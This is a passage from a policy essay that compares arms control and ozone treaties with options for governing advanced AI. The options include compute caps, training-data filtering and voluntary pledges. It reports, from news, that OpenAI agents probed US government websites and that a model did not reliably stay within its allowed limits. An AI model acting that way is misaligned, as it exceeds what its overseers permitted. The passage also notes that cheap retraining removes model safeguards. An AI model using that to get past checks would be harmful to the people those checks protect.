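Tonnage is therefore an imperfect measure of success. Syria declared less than 2% of the total declared by all members, yet the small part of its stockpile that it concealed was enough for further attacks. Destroying a declared stockpile also doesn't remove the ability to make more. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody used a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility.

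Still, the Chemical Weapons Convention compares well with the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors have verified the destruction of huge chemical arsenals, and when Syria cheated, an independent body provided other governments with evidence. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, governments had to wait thirteen years for Russia to admit responsibility.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Du Pont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer and governments began serious negotiations. Firms could develop alternatives but had little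 reason to until they expected a ban.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop almost completely. This was differential technological development through an institution, since the same rules restricted the dangerous product and created a market for its replacements. None of this required restricting knowledge of how to make CFCs, which had been public for decades and still is.

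Three measures made it worthwhile to comply:

- Producers could sell substitutes, and a rule that applied to all of them meant that no firm lost customers by switching first.
- Members could not trade CFCs, or many products containing them, with countries outside the agreement.
- Poorer countries had about ten extra years and received money for the change, over $4 billion so far.

The trade measures become stronger as more countries join. Suppose switching to substitutes costs a country 2 units, and losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 5. Leaving aside the benefits of protecting the ozone layer, most of which it would get anyway, the country gains by joining once members account for more than 40% of that trade. If the fund pays it 1 unit towards the switch, the threshold falls to 20%. A few large countries joining can therefore lead all the others to join, and every country eventually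 did.

As a result, use of the controlled substances has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect ozone over the Antarctic to recover to its 1980 level around 2066. Some producers have cheated. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The scientists could trace the gas without permission to visit factories because it had drifted across the border to their instruments.

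The agreement also led many manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

Greenhouse gases in general have proved much harder to control. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had no trade measures comparable to the Montreal Protocol's, the United States never ratified it, and cheap substitutes for fossil fuels did not yet exist. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1997. The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that regulation can work when substitutes are affordable, but governments were fortunate to have affordable substitutes in that case.

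### Rivalry, competition and capitalism

Treaties have the clearest record in managing rivalry between states. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, drafted the NPT and banned biological weapons while remaining enemies. Governments can therefore reduce some of the danger from a rivalry without ending the rivalry itself. But those gains depended on both sides continuing to want them, as the end of New START shows.

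Regulation has also changed how competing firms behave, without requiring a change of economic system. Chemical companies that had resisted acting alone could accept a rule that bound their rivals equally, and they remained private and profitable.

No change of economic system seems to have reduced a catastrophic risk. The closest test is Russia's move from a planned economy to a market one in the 1990s. The number of warheads fell steeply, but the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles in 1987 and signed the first START treaty in July 1991, before the Soviet Union broke up. Improved relations explain the fall better than private ownership does. Arms control has since declined between capitalist countries.

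Biopreparat strengthens the earlier objection to blaming capitalism alone, since no shareholder profited from the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Reformers can reply that the Soviet Union was responding to capitalist enemies. This explains Stalin's bomb well, but Biopreparat less well, since it grew after the United States had publicly given up its own biological weapons. Those who blame unaccountable power can also fairly reply that the Soviet Union was no test of democratic control. But the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel all hold competitive elections and keep nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before most of its people could vote.

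The reformers' best reply is that private wealth can clearly delay protection. Du Pont and other producers disputed the case for regulating CFCs for years, and fossil fuel companies did the same over climate change for much longer. But the ozone case suggests that governments can overcome this obstruction by making the safer product profitable, at least where one exists. Reformers can also point out that there have been few changes of economic system, so the lack of a successful example does not prove that success is impossible, though it does make such a change a poor thing to rely on for safety.

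### Conditions for a successful agreement

| Agreement | What a cheat could gain | How others could find out | What compliance brought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A decisive secret weapon | Inspection and UN ownership | Little until the last stage | No agreement, and over 10,000 weapons by 1959 |
| NPT | A few bombs, which may deter a stronger enemy | Audits of material, intelligence | Civilian technology, and often an ally's protection | Nine nuclear states |
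| New START | A slightly larger arsenal | Satellites, data and inspections | Equal limits on the rival | 1,550 deployed warheads each until 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A secret weapon that few could detect | Mostly defectors and intelligence | Little that anyone could verify | Biopreparat, with over 30,000 staff |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A weapon useful mainly against civilians | Inspection of stockpiles and industry | Verified destruction of rivals' weapons | 72,304 tonnes destroyed, but attacks in Syria |
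| Montreal Protocol | Modest profits | Trade records and air samples | Substitutes, trade and payments | About 99% of use ended |

The most successful agreements left little to gain from cheating. When a single violation could be very valuable, as with a first nuclear bomb, governments needed thorough inspection and powerful allies willing to impose penalties, and they still failed to stop North Korea. It also helps if outsiders can detect a violation without the violator's consent, which is much easier with a reactor or a cloud of CFC-11 than with a fermenter inside a vaccine factory.

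Governments should benefit from complying at each stage, because one that must give something up first may never receive its reward. Wallace criticized the Baruch Plan on these grounds. The Multilateral Fund, which makes the Montreal payments, avoids the problem by paying poorer countries while they convert their factories. Someone must also be willing to punish violators that have powerful allies, and none of these agreements has a reliable way to do that.

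Six cases cannot show how much each condition contributes, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a further difficulty in 1996, arguing that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. This applies to some chemical weapons, which armies were already willing to discard. It applies less to the ozone agreement, which ended production of a profitable industry's main product in countries that had shown no sign of stopping on their own.

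The long delays in this record are its most worrying feature for a technology that could cause a sudden catastrophe. The ozone agreement was comparatively quick, and it still came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and governments did not ban its possession until 1993. People survived these delays because the damage was gradual or limited. Governments might save some time by creating an inspectorate before they agree on everything it should inspect. The IAEA opened in 1957, so it already had inspectors and some experience when its work expanded to most of the world under the NPT in 1970.

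## Advanced AI as a test of both routes

Nuclear knowledge was fairly easy to distinguish from the institutions that used it, because chemists at a Berlin research institute discovered fission and governments built the bomb. In AI, one company often does the research, trains a model and sells access to it. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers called weights. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model, so a single upload both publishes knowledge and deploys a technology.

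The models also produce new knowledge. Nielsen mentions AlphaChip, a DeepMind system that has helped design several generations of Google's AI chips. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the increase is plausible. A government that limits which models companies may train therefore also limits what people will learn, and a ban on some kinds of AI research also restricts what companies can sell.

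### A prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg, 2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. Acemoglu signed as well, although his proposals are about who steers technology. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

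The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to tell when a model has come too close to what is prohibited. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it resembles the licensing of reactors or medicines, which is a form of institutional governance. But nobody can meet the conditions yet, so for now licensing would have the same effect as a ban.

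The institute also released an American poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the unregulated development then under way. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

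### A treaty that limits research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that shows what a prohibition might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join.

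The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would apply even to new models well behind the best ones already on sale. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

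These limits would soon weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips would then need the following time to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today:

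| Further years of research | Computation needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 week |

After a little over four years, the computation needed would fall below 10^22 FLOP, and the owner would not even need approval. The threefold rate is an average, and a single discovery could weaken the limits with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, produced a sevenfold saving on its own.

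Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but conclude that this treaty needs them. Members would restrict work on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict methods of training on scattered computers that inspectors would miss, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international office would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

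Each country would punish its own violators and set up a secure channel for researchers who accidentally found a forbidden result. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. The draft also suggests paying experts to do other work, much as Szilard proposed in 1940. Western governments did this for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

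The number of people to watch depends on how much expertise warrants watching. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could plausibly track the companies' technical staff, but not everyone with basic knowledge. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might work on a different kind of AI unnoticed. The limits on chips help here, because a secret team with few chips cannot test most ideas at full scale.

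A more serious weakness is that inspecting a suspected site would require the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Unless a suspect has to abstain, each could block an inspection of itself, which is close to the veto that Baruch refused to accept in 1946. Each could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and could threaten to leave.

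The treaty may also be harder to verify now than when Scher and colleagues drafted it. They thought the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. If existing models can do a quarter of a leading laboratory's research, inspectors would also have to check how people use those models, which is much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for their treaty does not exist.

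### Keeping dangerous biology out of the model

Knowledge restraint can also apply only to AI models, leaving human researchers free to read what they like. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without material on dangerous biology still lacks that knowledge after someone tampers with its weights.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they compiled a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and discarded any document that contained at least two of those terms, about one in twelve. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering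 took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. The original questions were a poor test, since always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. There, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

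O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens of text about the missing biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but not the effects of filtering.

When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it answered well, so a model that can search the web may be able to look up what was filtered out of its training data. Retraining combined with supplied text defeated all of their defences. The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs.

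Retraining is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that somebody with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that getting the text would be the real obstacle, since producing a harmless substitute and its tests had cost over $200,000. That seems right for an amateur, but a trained virologist could probably assemble the papers without much trouble.

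Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein models, which biologists use to predict how mutations affect a protein. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models of five sizes. The larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins than the smaller ones did, and hardly any of their ability with other proteins. But the effect varied by virus family. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. The filtering would therefore offer almost no protection against another experiment with H5N1, which is an influenza virus.

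Restoring the largest model's lost abilities took at most about $80 of computing time. The cost rose roughly in proportion to size between the two largest models. If that trend continued, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which a government or a rich cult could still easily afford.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that filtering has more effect in larger models. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. When they deleted individual words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the figure was only about a 30th. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted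 capabilities but notes that errors and high costs make it difficult on large datasets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, that researchers found ineffective.

Filtering is worth doing because it takes few resources and stops people who cannot retrain a model. But every developer of a capable open model would have to do it, and Nielsen observes that DeepSeek's models seem to have few or no safeguards against biological misuse. Somebody would have to require developers to filter, so this form of restraint also depends on institutions.

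### How long a lead lasts

A company can also keep its weights and methods to itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in "Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months" (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly below the closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, though their margins of error overlap. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

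Four months is far shorter than the half decade that von Neumann allowed for military secrets, but it measures how quickly other developers match a model's overall ability. They can do this by finding their own methods or by training on the model's answers, so a particular technique may stay secret for longer. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

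The usefulness of such a delay depends on how quickly people can build a defence. If a company gives its best hacking model to software firms first, they have about half a year to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equivalent. Half a year would help much less against a new virus, because even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to test and approve. A country that pauses alone gains about as little time as a company does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began.

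### Governing deployment

If secrecy lasts only months, most of the protection has to come from elsewhere. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it should come from the places where people use AI. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Researchers may invent an AI method quickly, but companies still have to turn it into products, and people adopt those slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators can step in at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with how much power people give a system than with how intelligent it is.

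They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so the better defences are email filters and careful banks. They recommend resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, which includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and wide access to defensive tools. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI from spreading, because such rules become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. If the rules did work, everyone would depend on a few companies and be affected by their failures.

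This argument is convincing for most products. A hospital or an airline has strong reasons to test a system before trusting it, and a regulator can require it to. The argument is much less convincing for deliberate attacks, because adoption is slow when people are careful, and an attacker doesn't have to be. Resilience also assumes that enough survives a disaster for people to recover and learn from it.

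### Computing power as a chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to controlling the spread of AI is strongest against secrecy and weaker against controls on hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, proposed such controls well before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some useful ways. Nobody can copy them quickly, frontier training needs thousands of them, and inspectors can count them.

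Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that the chips need, and ASML is still the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. China has its own growing industry, so the chokepoint is incomplete, but inspectors would still have fewer factories to watch than most nuclear inspectors have had.

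Inspectors might also permit some uses of a chip and prevent others. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange much more data during training than when they run a finished model. If a data centre's owner is allowed to install only slow connections between chips, large-scale training becomes impractical, but customers can keep using existing models. A regulator could also raise the limit on training gradually as she learned more, which is what Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for new technologies in general.

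The comparison with uranium fails once training is over. A bomb uses up its material, but people can copy a model's weights without limit and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them. Controlling chips can therefore delay a dangerous model but does little once someone leaks or publishes it. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the number of chips needed, whereas a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chip control, the institutional measure most like nuclear control, will therefore work only for some years unless research is also slowed.

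### A superintelligence that does as it is told

Nielsen argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its users enormous power. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on whether people could control it, as much of the debate does. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A careful company's model would refuse, but armed forces, open-source developers and people who value truth for its own sake will want models without the safeguards that make it refuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Nielsen cites Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of retraining made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses.

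The invented attackers from the earlier comparison of amateurs, insiders and governments show how much this could matter. If 10,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of completing each of five steps, one can expect 0.1 successes. If AI raises that chance to 50%, the expected number rises to about 312. Suppose the authorities then screen DNA orders so well that only 1% of attempts get past that step. About six would still succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a defence outside the model can do a great deal, but for a pandemic virus six successes would be a catastrophe. (The trial with novices in 2025 found nothing close to such a large effect from the models of that time.)

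Nielsen says the best sceptical answer to his argument is that institutions will respond to problems as they arise. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of innovations and expects it to keep working in the short term, but he doubts that it would work against a sudden jump in capability. In 1945 Admiral Leahy, an explosives expert and adviser to President Truman, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

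Nielsen concludes that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities because it makes AI more useful and profitable. He thinks it does this without making the world better able to withstand those capabilities. One reader replied that developers could align a superintelligence not to invent anything that human institutions cannot handle. That would help only if every powerful system followed this principle, and Nielsen argues that some people will not want that.

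Nielsen argues persuasively that control is not enough, but his claim that work on control is harmful overall is weaker. He does not estimate how much that work speeds AI up, and people who cannot control a superintelligence could not use it to defend themselves. His argument also implies that both routes have limits, because a well-run company with a safe product can still add to the danger, and the dangerous knowledge may not exist anywhere yet when the company releases the model.

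### Whether anyone can choose the course

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In "The future of AI is already written" (2025), they argue that people do not choose the course of technology. They note that inventors often make the same discovery independently, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same tools and institutions. They conclude that any technology that brings a large enough advantage will arrive, because those who refuse it lose out to those who adopt it. In their view, people can choose only whether to build it themselves or wait for others to.

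The three founders profit if investors and engineers believe this, but their claim is close to Bostrom's completion conjecture and Dafoe's account of competition between states, so it deserves an answer on its merits. The technologies that people have refused are the best examples in the founders' favor. Edited embryos and mirror bacteria offer little that people cannot get in other ways, whereas AI that could do most jobs would be worth a large part of the world economy.

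Their conclusion still doesn't follow. Like the completion conjecture, their argument leaves the timing open. If the dates were fixed, Mechanize's own work could not bring automation closer. Governments have already affected the timing in AI, as when the United States restricted the sale of chipmaking machines to China. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil do show that restraint by one company is unlikely to last while its rivals continue.

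### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic provided the clearest case of a company abandoning restraint. It had voluntarily promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, but nobody could hold it to that promise. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company had dropped the pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model likewise takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

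OpenAI provides the best evidence on the other side. In September 2026 it paused training of its latest models after its agents, which are models that act on their own, had probed American government websites. The Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." that training would resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do.

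OpenAI showed restraint despite competition, at least for a time, giving up revenue and research while its rivals went on selling their models. But both decisions came after something had gone wrong, and the company had a commercial reason for the second, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a firm to hold back such a product. The episode is not evidence against Nielsen's argument, because the fault was a lack of control, and a version that obeyed its users perfectly would have been ready for sale.

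The other events of that September show neither outcome yet. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, according to the news agency ANI. Admitting evaluators does not slow a company down, but they could carry out the inspections that a later agreement would need. Like Joliot in 1939, Amodei accepts the principle of going slower but wants the agreement to cover everyone who could otherwise go ahead.

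Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord, described in the Associated Press article "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", is voluntary. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty, so even excellent auditors could only report what they found. The accord also sets no limit on how fast or how far the companies may advance AI.

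The United States and China agreed that month to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to regular talks, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". The two governments used different names for the talks, and neither promised to stop or slow anything. Scher and colleagues also propose building confidence before asking anyone to accept limits, so the talks could be a first step towards a treaty. The talks could equally go on for years, as the negotiations over inspecting biological weapons did, while the models improve.
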